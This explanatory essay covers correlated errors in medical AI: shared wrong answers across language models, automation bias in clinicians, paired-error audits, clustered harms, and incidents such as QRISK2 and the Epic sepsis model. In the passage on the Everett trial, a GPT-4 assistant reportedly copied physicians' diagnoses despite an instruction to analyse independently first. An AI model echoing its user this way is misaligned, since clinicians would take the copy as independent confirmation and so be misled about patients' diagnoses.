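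All three members of a group chose the same wrong answer on 5.9% of questions on average. If three models that are each right 80% of the time made independent errors, they would do this on only about 0.1% of four-option questions. When it happens, the doctor sees a unanimous answer and has no reason to doubt it. The rate was 7.5% for three sizes of one company's model and 4.5% for three similar-sized models from different companies. But it was 7% for three much larger models from different companies, so the seller's name wasn't a reliable guide. (With only 200 questions, a difference of three points is six questions.)

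Asking one model repeatedly helped even less. Wind and colleagues put each question to eight of the models several times, usually 20, and took each model's most common answer. Accuracy without reference material rose from 79.3% to 80.0%. The gain was much larger when clinicians wrote a short explanation of the relevant facts for each question, with average accuracy across all 34 models rising from 73.5% to 94.1%. The clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote them, so this is an upper limit rather than something a hospital could expect. But it suggests that many of the shared errors came from missing knowledge, which a better source can sometimes supply when another model can't.

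Giving models the same source can also cause shared errors. When all the models received the same passages from a radiology website, average accuracy rose to 76.0%, but the groups' unanimous wrong answers rose slightly, from 5.9% to 6.5%.

### The measurement that would settle the question

The most useful figure for a hospital is the share of patients its current model misses that another model would find while raising no more false alarms than staff can handle. Measuring this requires running both models on the same patients. Comparing lists of known weaknesses isn't enough. Amoei and colleagues point out that a clinician and a language model can both tend to fix on a first impression but do so in different cases, and the same is true of two models.

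The true diagnosis has to come from evidence independent of the models, such as a biopsy, a more detailed scan or the later course of the patient's illness. A third language model is a poor substitute. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging other models overrates those less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

Reviewers also need to check some patients whom every reader considered healthy. In the brain-bleed study, for example, they could re-examine a random 500 of the 3,517 scans that nobody had flagged. Even if they found no bleeds, the true rate among all 3,517 could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 21 missed bleeds, which is a lot compared with the 176 that the study confirmed. Later scans and readmissions could narrow that range.

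The study must also be large. In the earlier table, both models missed the same 4% of sick patients. If a study with 176 bleeds found that rate, it would have 7 joint misses, and the 95% confidence interval would run from 1.9% to 8.0%. With 1,000 bleeds, the interval would run from 2.9% to 5.4%. At the rate of bleeds in that emergency department, finding 1,000 would take about 22,000 scans, so several hospitals would probably have to combine their results.

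Radiologists who know the final diagnosis could look at the scan again to find out why both models missed a patient. If they still can't see the disease, the patient needs a different test. If they can see it, the next step is to try a third model trained on different records and labels. If it detects the disease in many of these patients, the first two models probably share a flaw, and the hospital would do better to replace one than keep both. If it misses them too, the cases may be hard for every current model, or all three may have the same flaw, and a human reader is likely to be the better check.

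## Do clinicians catch a shared error or repeat it?

With most hospital AI, a clinician makes the final decision, so hospitals usually count the clinician as a check on the model. In a health system that runs one model everywhere, clinicians may be the only check that varies from site to site. How much they help depends on how often they are wrong about the same patients as the model, and on how seeing the model's answer changes their judgement.

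In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), reliability researchers at City University London, treated a clinician and a computer as a two-channel system. They analysed a program that marks suspicious features on mammograms (breast X-rays). A radiologist can read the films alone and then look at the marks, or look at both together. If the radiologist and the program work separately, Littlewood and Miller's formula for joint failures applies to them as it does to software.

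If the radiologist sees the marks from the start, the computer's output can change how she reads, and separate tests of the two no longer predict the result. Strigini and colleagues then write the radiologist's miss rate as

P(reader misses) = P(reader misses | model finds) × P(model finds) + P(reader misses | model misses) × P(model misses)

where the bar means "given that". For shared errors, the important term is P(reader misses | model misses). It goes up if radiologists search less carefully when they see no marks. Strigini and colleagues doubted that radiologists would always keep to separate reading, even under instructions to do so.

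### How much the errors overlap when each works alone

Clinicians and models probably fail in different ways. Amoei and colleagues mention burnout, fatigue and a tendency to favor recently seen diagnoses as causes of human error. Language models invent facts, and their accuracy can change when the same clinical information comes in a different order. However, models learn largely from text that people wrote, so they may also pick up the same biases that mislead clinicians.

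The best evidence that clinicians can act as a check on a model comes from Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They used 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Physicians had submitted 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses for these cases, and the researchers asked each of five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for its five most likely diagnoses. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they were less likely to agree on the same wrong diagnosis than two models that were both wrong.

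Zöller and colleagues then combined the lists with a formula that gave more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses and to more accurate contributors. Adding one physician's list improved the results of every model, although four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician.

The paper's figures can also be used to estimate how often physicians and models are wrong about the same cases, whether or not they give the same wrong answer. Physicians left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 49% of cases, and the most accurate model did so in 34%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed it in 17% of cases. The estimate is about 24%, or 1.4 times as many. For the least accurate model, the ratio was about 1.3.

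Groups of five physicians missed the diagnosis in only 22% of cases, but the cases they missed were often hard for the models too. Such a group and the best model both missed it in about 15% of cases, twice the 7.5% expected. A physician's errors therefore overlap with a model's, though a second opinion from either still catches a lot. (These models are now old, and the platform may have favoured cases that were interesting to teach with, so the exact figures may not apply to current models in hospitals.)

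Mammography models are also more likely to miss cancers that radiologists find difficult. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested two models on 729 breast cancers from an Australian programme in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In about a quarter of these patients, reviewers could see the cancer on an earlier mammogram that both original radiologists had reported as normal. The two models missed 17% and 20% of these cancers, compared with 10% and 13% of the rest. Both models also did worse when two expert radiologists disagreed about where the cancer was. The better model missed 4.5% of cancers when the experts' markings matched almost perfectly and 9.2% when they matched poorly.

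Jiang and colleagues suggest that adding a model to double reading could find over 80% of the cancers that both radiologists miss. That figure is probably too high, because the models seem to have read the later mammograms, on which radiologists did find the cancer. The better model detected nearly 90% of the cancers that reviewers couldn't see on the earlier images even with hindsight, which would be hard to explain if it had read those images.

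### When the model's advice is wrong

The physicians in Zöller's study never saw the models' answers, but a clinician in a hospital usually will. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2026) tested the effect of wrong advice in a randomised trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could optionally consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

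Half of the physicians received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the group with unaltered advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%, an adjusted difference of 18 percentage points. These averages appear to include the three cases without errors, so the drop in the three cases with errors was probably about twice as large.

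The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how much worse the physicians did than they would have alone. Part of the difference between the groups may come from the good advice that helped the control group. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the trial also had no untrained group. The course didn't prevent the effect, but it may have reduced it.

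Sánchez also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Again, the comparison is between good and bad advice. Wrong suggestions were also unusually common in the experiment (12 of the 40 test cases), and no patient's care depended on the ratings.

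In a small eye-tracking study, also in Sánchez's review, ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI. On cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without it and 39% with it. So readers often repeated AI errors they could have caught, even though the AI had marked nothing rather than giving a wrong diagnosis.

The Strigini formula calculates how much the AI must improve detection in other cases to offset this. If a model misses 100 of 1,000 cancers, readers at the study's rates would find 71 of those 100 on their own but only 39 with the AI, a loss of 32. To break even, the AI must help them find 32 more of the 900 cancers it detects, an improvement of 3.6 percentage points.

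Large trials suggest that AI can improve breast cancer screening. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which include those that both the AI and the radiologists missed, were no more common with AI.

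A gain of this size can still leave some patients worse off. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) used data from a UK trial to study how wrong computer output affects the people reading mammograms. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed readings of 180 mammograms by 50 professionals and warned that computer aids may make some decisions worse and that common assessment methods can miss this.

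In a health system with one model, automation bias also makes clinicians' errors more alike. Suppose the model misses a patient's cancer, and the patient sees two radiologists at different hospitals. At the rates in the eye-tracking study, both radiologists would miss the cancer 8% of the time without AI (0.29 × 0.29) and 37% of the time if they used the same model (0.61 × 0.61), assuming their errors on such cancers are otherwise independent. The true figures would probably both be higher, because some cancers are hard for everyone to detect. But a second hospital offers much less protection if the same missing mark influences both radiologists.

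The over-reliance seen in automation bias also occurs with human advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. A second doctor who has read the first doctor's conclusion may therefore also be a poor independent check.

### Clinicians also ignore good advice

Some studies instead found that clinicians relied on AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The AI alone was more accurate than most of them, but its help didn't improve their average accuracy because they gave its answers too little weight. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, GPT-4 alone had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92%, compared with 76% for physicians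 who used it and 74% for those who didn't.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* studied real consultations and compared the clinical notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assistance with those of physicians who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, so the physicians don't seem to have copied the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But this kind of test could easily miss deference in the few cases where the chatbot was wrong.

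These findings are compatible with the automation-bias trials, because a clinician who can't tell good advice from bad may reject some of the good and accept some of the bad. The meta-analysis *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with AI did not always do better than AI alone.

### Who should answer first

One safeguard is to have clinicians record their own opinion before they see the model's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research in which physicians deferred more to a model when they saw its suggestion first, especially when it came with an explanation.

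But the model may then copy the clinician. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US physicians a version of GPT-4 that was supposed to analyse each case independently, compare its analysis with the physician's and comment on the differences. One group saw the model's analysis first. The other wrote three possible diagnoses, then pasted them into the model with the case.

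The researchers later sampled 58 cases, 29 from each group, and checked how often the model's list included all three of a physician's diagnoses. It did so in 48% of cases when the model had seen the physician's list, and in 3%, or one case in 29, when it hadn't. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the trial, quotes an instruction that the model appeared not to follow, which was to finish its own analysis "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input".

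The check was exploratory and small, and a list that includes the physician's ideas isn't necessarily wrong. But a physician who saw the model repeat all three of her diagnoses could take this as confirmation when the model was partly copying her. Telling the model to ignore her answer didn't reliably work, so it is safer to run the model without her answer and have separate software compare the two answers.

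In breast screening, an AI and a clinician can already read the same mammograms independently. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* tested a commercial AI as one of the two readers on 275,900 past mammograms. Double reading with the AI was at least non-inferior to the original double reading by two humans, including in cancer detection and recall rates, and it reduced the workload by 30% to 44.8%.

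Keeping clinicians' judgment independent of the model may sometimes reduce accuracy. In the Everett trial, physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the model answered second and 85% when it answered first. The difference between 82% and 85% wasn't significant overall, but physicians who saw the model's answer first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The model alone averaged 87%, so physicians could improve their scores by relying on it. If a model is more accurate than its users, deferring to it can reduce the total number of errors but increase the proportion that are shared.

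### Losing the skill to disagree

Clinicians can correct a model only if they can do the task without it, and regular use of AI may weaken that ability. Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before their clinics introduced an AI that detects polyps, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

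The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the fall. It also doesn't show whether any loss of skill lasts. If the effect is real, it is especially worrying when one model serves everyone, because clinicians at every site could lose practice at the same task. Sending a patient to another hospital would then help less, even if the doctor there worked without AI.

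AI may still be worth using in colonoscopy. Sánchez reports a randomised trial in which it raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. But doctors who rely on it may become worse at finding the growths it misses. Always requiring clinicians to give their own opinion first might help them stay in practice, though the studies in Sánchez's review didn't test this.

### The paired-error audit

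Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure the overlap between clinicians' errors and a language model's errors before adopting the model, because the overlap depends on the task, the patients, the model and the clinicians. Clinicians diagnose a set of cases without AI, and a fixed version of the model diagnoses the same cases from the same information. Reviewers then compare both answers with a reference diagnosis, using rules they set in advance, and sort the cases into four groups: both right, only the clinicians wrong, only the model wrong, and both wrong. In the hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases mentioned earlier, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%.

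| Result | Cases in the audit | Cases expected if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 845 | 837 |
| Only the clinician wrong | 80 | 88 |
| Only the model wrong | 60 | 68 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 7 |

The rate of shared errors is 1.5%, which is 2.1 times the 0.71% expected if the errors were independent. The correlation between the two sets of errors is only about 0.10, which could look negligible in a report that left out the counts.

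Even this pair could be very useful. The model is right in 80 of the 95 cases that clinicians get wrong, or 84%, compared with 92.5% if the errors were independent. How many of those 80 errors it prevents depends on what clinicians do with its advice. If they accept a fraction a of its correct advice in those cases, and follow a fraction b of its wrong advice in the 60 cases they would have got right, the number of errors becomes

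95 − 80a + 60b

Clinicians who always ignore the model make 95 errors, and those who always follow it make 75. If they accept half of its advice at random, they make 85. If they accept 80% of the good advice and only 20% of the bad, they make 43. Most of the potential benefit therefore depends on clinicians telling good advice from bad. An audit in which clinicians and the model answer separately can't measure this, so Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to repeat the audit with clinicians using the model.

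They also recommend sending disagreements to an independent second clinician. In this example, the second clinician would have to review at least 140 of the 1,000 cases, which is substantial extra work. None of the 15 shared errors would be among them unless the first clinician and the model gave different wrong answers.

### Why small audits rarely give a clear answer

Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might reject a model if the shared error rate exceeds 1.2 times the independence baseline, which would be a limit of 0.855% in the example. To allow for chance, the pair passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval is below the limit. If the interval includes the limit, the hospital needs to review more cases or restrict how it uses the model.

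With 1,000 cases, a pair can pass only if it has 2 or fewer shared errors, although an independent pair would have about 7 on average. A result of 3 to 14 shared errors is inconclusive. The table below shows how often each result would occur for an independent pair and for a pair with the overlap in the example.

| True rate of shared errors | Pass | Inconclusive | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71% (independent) | 3% | 97% | under 1% |
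| 1.5% (2.1 times the baseline) | almost never | 47% | 53% |

If a hospital ran a small audit and treated every result except a pass as proof of dangerous overlap, it would wrongly flag 97% of independent pairs. Ignoring the confidence interval and accepting any pair with eight or fewer shared errors isn't a good solution either. The hospital would then reject 29% of independent pairs and accept about a quarter of pairs with 1.5 times the expected overlap.

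Amoei and colleagues acknowledge that even with 20,000 cases, an independent pair passes only 60% of the time. Reviewing that many cases at ten minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours. Serious errors are even harder to measure. If a seriously harmful outcome occurs in 1% of cases, an audit of 1,000 would include only about ten, too few to estimate how often the clinician and the model both fail on them.

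The limit of 1.2 may also be too strict. In Zöller and colleagues' data, physicians and models missed the same cases about 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as they would if their errors were independent, so those pairs would also fail, even though combining their answers improved accuracy. Eckhardt and Lee's theory also suggests that few real pairs would be independent. A less accurate model could pass more easily. If a model were wrong in 20% of cases but its errors were independent of the clinicians', it would pass, yet both would be wrong in 1.9% of cases, compared with 1.5% for the pair that fails. Amoei and colleagues also require the model to be accurate enough, but a contract or law that set only an overlap limit could favour the worse model.

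An advantage of using one model across a health system is that its hospitals can pool their audits. If forty hospitals each reviewed 500 cases, they would have 20,000 cases for that model, but only 2,000 per model if they were split evenly among ten models. The pooled result would be an average, though, and could hide a hospital where clinicians and the model share many more errors. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such an audit of its own clinicians and a language model.

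An audit can also go out of date when the model or its users change. Suppose an update reduces the model's errors from 75 to 65 per 1,000 cases but increases the errors it shares with clinicians from 15 to 25. The model is more accurate, but it now catches only 70 of the clinicians' 95 errors instead of 80. Amoei and colleagues call this complementarity drift and recommend a new audit after every material version change. They expect repeated audits to be hardest where sellers update their models often.

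## Are errors worse when they happen together?

A hospital can't tell from a paired-error audit, even a good one, whether a hundred errors with one cause do more harm than a hundred with separate causes.

On the additive view, errors are no worse when they happen together. A patient whose cancer is missed suffers the same harm whether the same thing happens to nobody else that month or to ninety-nine others, so the total harm is the number of errors multiplied by the average harm per error. A shared model is then no worse than several models that make equally many errors on average, as in the earlier example of the 500 patients. On the non-additive view, some harms grow faster than the number of errors, so a cluster of errors does more damage than the same errors spread over many years.

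### Why simply counting errors is reasonable

A health system with a shared model may go a long time without a large failure. If a fault strikes in 3% of years, there is a 74% chance of a decade without one. If ten independent models each carry the same risk and each serves a tenth of the hospitals, the chance of a decade without a fault in any of them is 5%. Each fault would affect fewer hospitals, but would need its own investigation, correction and letters to patients.

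Counting errors also shows that diversity can cause harm. When two models differed in accuracy, giving each of them half the hospitals led to 55 more wrong diagnoses a year. Anyone who would accept those errors to avoid a cluster should be able to justify them to the patients affected. A feeling that disasters are worse than accidents doesn't seem enough, so the argument has to identify some extra harm that clustering causes.

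### Where the extra harm could come from

Shared errors can do more harm because patients lose an independent second opinion. If 20 of 100 misdiagnosed patients go to another hospital, an independent model that errs on 10% of them would correct about 18 of the diagnoses, while the same model might correct none. This is compatible with the additive view, in which total harm is the sum of the harm from each error, because more errors remain uncorrected (100 instead of 82). But it applies only to patients who go elsewhere.

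Errors can also fall mostly on one group of patients. A missed diagnosis may do more damage to someone who already struggles to get care, and if many people in one community are affected, they are less able to help each other. Some people also think a given loss matters more when it falls on those who are already badly off. These concerns are about who gets hurt rather than about errors clustering in time, since ten separate models could all be biased against the same group, and a shared model's errors could fall evenly on everyone.

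Harm most clearly grows faster than the number of errors when the health system lacks the capacity to correct them all at once. Suppose a fault leaves 1,000 patients in need of a new scan, and the health system can fit in 150 extra scans a month. If the patients turn up evenly over two years, nobody waits. If they all turn up in one week, the last patient waits almost seven months, and the total wait is about 3,300 patient-months. With 500 patients, the total would be about 830 patient-months, so doubling the number of patients quadruples the total wait.

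Scattered errors rarely make the news, but a large failure can damage trust and deter even people it didn't affect. If a screening programme invites two million people a year and bad publicity lowers attendance by one percentage point, 20,000 fewer people get screened, which could be more than the original fault affected. However, bad publicity doesn't always lower attendance.

### A shock that more hospitals cannot average away

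Banks and insurers reduce risk by pooling many separate losses, because a bad year for one borrower is usually an ordinary year for another. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee of the US Federal Reserve prove that pooling stops working when the losses share a cause. Their theorem adapts a standard result about loan portfolios to AI agents that run on one base model.

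In hospital terms, each site has some ordinary harm every year, which averages μ and is independent of the other sites. With probability p, a common shock also strikes and adds an average harm of M at every site. As the number of sites grows, the average harm per site in the worst years approaches

μ + M × p ÷ (1 − τ)

Here τ is the share of years left out of the average. If τ is 95%, the formula gives the average over the worst 5% of years, which economists call the expected shortfall. The formula holds as long as p is no larger than 1 − τ.

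In Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative example, scaled up to patients, each hospital has 15 ordinary errors a year and a 3% chance of a shock that adds 100. The expected number of errors is 15 + 3 = 18 a year. But the shock occurs in three-fifths of the worst 5% of years, so the average in those years is 15 + 60 = 75. The table assumes, as their simulation does, that ordinary harm is low in most years and occasionally high (an exponential distribution).

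| Hospitals | Errors per hospital in the worst 5% of years, without the shock | The same, with the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 98 |
| 40 | 20 | 78 |
| Very many | 15 | 75 |

Forty hospitals together have much milder bad years than one hospital alone if there is no shock. The shock removes most of that benefit, and the figure never falls below 75, however many hospitals are pooled. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of many triage assistants running on one clinical model and one record system. The shock could be an update, or a change in the patients, that makes the model's scores wrong everywhere. They conclude that adding assistants provides no margin of safety, and they recommend limiting dependence on any single base model.

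Using different models helps in this calculation if their shocks are independent. With a very large number of hospitals, two models would lower the worst-year figure from 75 to 66, and ten would lower it to 32. The expected number stays at 18 in each case, so the theorem doesn't refute the additive view. Someone who only counts errors will look only at the expected number. The worst-year figure matters for some further reason, such as a shortage of scanners.

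Nobody knows p, the annual chance of a shock, for hospital AI. Nagaraj and Lee point out that the entire historical record may contain one shock or none, which makes the most important number the hardest to estimate. Twenty years without a shock would still be compatible with a p as high as 14%. In the example, the worst-year figure is 35 if p is 1% and 115 if p is 5%.

They also show that systems can have bad years together without sharing a model. In a version of their example with no common shock, the agents copy each other more when conditions are bad. Harm averages 17 per site overall and 29 in the worst years. Buying different models wouldn't prevent this if hospitals' agents accepted each other's triage decisions more readily on crowded nights.

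A shared model can also perform poorly all the time instead of failing suddenly. Sánchez reports that the Epic Sepsis Model scored 0.63 in an outside test, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Several of the best-documented failures of shared medical tools were steady faults like this that people discovered late.

### A risk score that measured spending

US health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score on one widely used algorithm. The algorithm predicted what patients would cost, not how ill they were. Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them and the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were. They made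 up 17.7% of the patients flagged for extra help, but would have made up 46.5% without the bias.

The shared element was the choice to predict cost. Obermeyer and colleagues describe this approach as industry-wide and say it affected millions of patients. Because the bias was part of the design, it presumably lasted as long as health systems used that version.

These programmes have a fixed number of places, as *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* points out, so the bias changed who got help, not how many. Counting the patients without a place would not have revealed the problem, which makes this the best example of harm from errors concentrated in one group.

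A second vendor might not have helped. The same paper notes that risk tools of this kind often predict future spending, and a rival tool with that target would tend to make the same mistake. According to Chicago Booth, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a version that combined predicted costs with predicted chronic conditions. Changing the target in this way reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports the original researchers' caution that they had studied a single algorithm at one academic medical centre. The national data partly address this limitation.

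### A heart-risk calculator with the wrong codes

QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years, and English GPs used it to decide whom to offer statins. In April 2016 TPP, which makes the GP record system SystmOne, found that the QRISK2 calculator in that system had been giving some wrong scores. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) puts the number of patients affected at 260,000 to 270,000, in 2,600 practices. Some of the errors dated back to 2009.

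The formula was sound. QRISK2 and SystmOne used different codes for diagnoses, and TPP made mistakes translating between them and left some codes out. According to an NHS England letter printed in Pulse's *In full*, doctors who typed in a patient's details by hand or used the online version got the right score.

So diversity in record systems limited this failure. *Statins alert following error in heart disease risk calculator* reports that the alert went to a third of GP surgeries, which suggests that the other two-thirds had software without the fault. A different risk formula inside SystmOne might not have helped, because it might have received the same wrong codes. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports that when TPP disabled its calculator, it could send doctors to the online version.

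The harm seems to have been small. MHRA (2016), the UK medicines regulator's statement, says that scores may have been too high or too low but the overall risk to patients was low. Most of the errors were slight, and a wrong score mattered mainly if it moved a patient across the threshold for treatment, which was 20% until 2014 and 10% afterwards. NHS England asked doctors to start with patients who weren't on statins and whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more.

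Judging by early estimates, repairing the fault didn't overwhelm anyone either. More than a quarter of a million reviews came up at once, but the average practice had about 100, and doctors could do many of them without an appointment. A very large national cluster of errors can be manageable if the repair work is spread out. There is less evidence about trust. Pulse quoted a warning that patients and then doctors would lose confidence in the tool, and the regulator checked whether other tools in SystmOne had similar faults, but neither shows that people stopped using it.

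### The breast-screening invitations

In May 2018, England's health secretary told Parliament that an estimated 450,000 women aged 68 to 71 had not received their final invitation to breast screening. Officials had blamed a computer algorithm, but the Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) found that they had misunderstood both the cause and the scale of the problem.

Most of the problem was a mismatch between two definitions of age. A November 2013 specification said services should invite women every 36 months until they turned 71. But since the late 1980s the software had chosen women by year of birth, so the last invitation came in the calendar year in which a woman turned 68, 69 or 70. Nobody seems to have noticed the discrepancy. The estimate eventually fell to about 122,000 women. The Review argued that if the specification never changed the policy, these women had mostly missed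 nothing. It found about 5,000 women, over nine years, who had missed an invitation they were due, largely because staff made mistakes with complicated software.

Public Health England's *Internal PHE investigation into the national breast screening incident of 2018* (2018) agrees that there was a mismatch but still calls the incident a system failure that affected more than 120,000 women. It adds that an algorithm for a research trial, which ran in 67 of the 80 local services, blocked a later attempt to bring invitations into line with the specification.

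Using different invitation software in each service would therefore have done little about the main problem, because every service worked under the same specification. It might even have made things worse, because staff errors with awkward software caused most of the truly missed invitations.

The episode does show what happens when an error is corrected everywhere at once. The 122,000 women averaged about 1,500 per local service. Services learned of the problem on the day it was announced publicly, and it took at least two weeks for all of them to receive lists of the women to contact. The Independent Breast Screening Review describes front-line staff as overwhelmed, although they worked evenings and weekends and offered the extra screenings quickly. Much of this strain and of the women's anxiety came from an announcement that overstated the problem.

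Most of the 2,496 women who answered the Review's survey said the episode hadn't reduced their trust in the programme, though many felt anxious, let down or angry. Only about 2% of the women who received the survey answered it, so the others may have felt differently.

A later incident had a simpler shared cause. The Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS Patient Screening Invitations* (2025) explains that an error in how GP practices registered a small minority of patients meant they were not invited to screening. The error affected four programmes, for bowel, breast and cervical cancer and for abdominal aortic aneurysm (a swelling of the body's main artery). Having separate programmes did not protect these patients, because all four relied on the same registration.

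### The race term in kidney equations

Laboratories estimate kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. For about two decades, the main equations in US laboratories raised the estimate if a patient's record said they were Black, which made the patient's kidneys look healthier. The MDRD equation multiplied the estimate by about 1.21, and its successor, CKD-EPI, by about 1.16.

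In the United States, an adult can generally start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimated kidney function falls to 20. If a Black patient's result was 18 without the race term, the CKD-EPI equation would give about 21 and MDRD about 22, so the patient would have to get sicker before waiting time began to count. Laboratories ran these equations on routine blood tests, so the race term probably raised the results of millions of people. In 2021, kidney specialists' organisations recommended an equation without it.

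Having two equations in use didn't help, because a patient could move from a laboratory that used one to a laboratory that used the other and still get an inflated result. The same concern came up with other clinical scores. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* quotes an academic organisation's comment that SOFA, a score used in intensive care, predicted deaths inaccurately in a pattern likely to divert resources away from Black patients.

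### Do a language model's errors recur?

The tools in these cases applied fixed rules, so they repeated their errors exactly. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, which might make its errors more scattered.

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of system on real patient records from north-west England. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025 that is well behind today's best, looked for problems with patients' medicines and proposed what to do. An experienced clinician then checked its work on 277 patients. The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem, but its full answer was right for only 130 of the 277 (46.9%).

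The researchers found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them into five patterns:

| Pattern | Failures |
|---|---|
| Acting with too much confidence when information was missing | 51 |
| Applying a standard guideline that didn't suit the patient | 49 |
| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 |
| Getting a fact wrong | 25 |
| Choosing a sensible goal but an unsafe way to reach it | 23 |

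If every practice in a region used the model, some of the failures would probably recur at each practice with a similar patient. For example, one woman took ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, as a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet because no single tablet contains 3.75 mg. The model mistook this for a duplicate prescription and advised stopping the smaller tablet. It often made this kind of mistake.

Other failures were less regular. The model misstated the contents of Monomil XL, a heart drug, for three patients, in a different way each time. When Normand and colleagues ran the model ten times on each patient, its scores varied substantially for most of them. It flagged a problem in 96.4% of runs for patients it had originally flagged and in 37.1% of runs for patients it had originally cleared.

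The errors therefore seem to be partly systematic and partly random. Running the model again might remove some of the random errors, but probably not the model's tendency to apply guidelines too rigidly. Normand and colleagues report that the patterns persisted in other models. However, they compared the models using an automated score for overall accuracy, which can't show whether the models failed on the same patients.

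The clinician judged that, if staff had followed the advice without checking it, 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm, and that one failure could have caused severe harm. The clinician could see the model's answers while reviewing each patient, which probably made the model look more accurate than it was. In a region-wide service, even mild errors could add up to a lot of extra work for GPs and pharmacists, most of it spent on the same few mistakes.

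## Is a shared error found and repaired sooner?

Defenders of a single model argue that shared errors are easier to find and repair. A mistake that recurs in forty hospitals leaves forty times as much evidence as a mistake in one, and the seller has to repair it only once. Critics answer that if every hospital gets the same wrong answer, comparing hospitals won't reveal the error. They add that updates sent to every site at once can spread faults as well as repairs.

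Getting from a wrong answer to a full repair takes six steps:

1. A clinician or analyst at one hospital notices something odd.
2. Hospitals pool their records to see whether it recurs elsewhere.
3. Someone compares the model's answers with a reference, such as confirmed diagnoses or another model's answers.
4. Investigators confirm that the model is responsible, and not chance or a change in the patients.
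5. The seller or the hospitals correct the model or switch it off.
6. Hospitals trace the patients it has already affected.

Sharing a model makes pooling and correction easier, but it doesn't make anyone look for errors.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly, and the model gives each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it before researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test in 2021.

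*Healthcare AI as Critical Digital Health Infrastructure* (2026) describes a study of Epic's sepsis model in 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. AUC is the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases. It raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations, and only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis.

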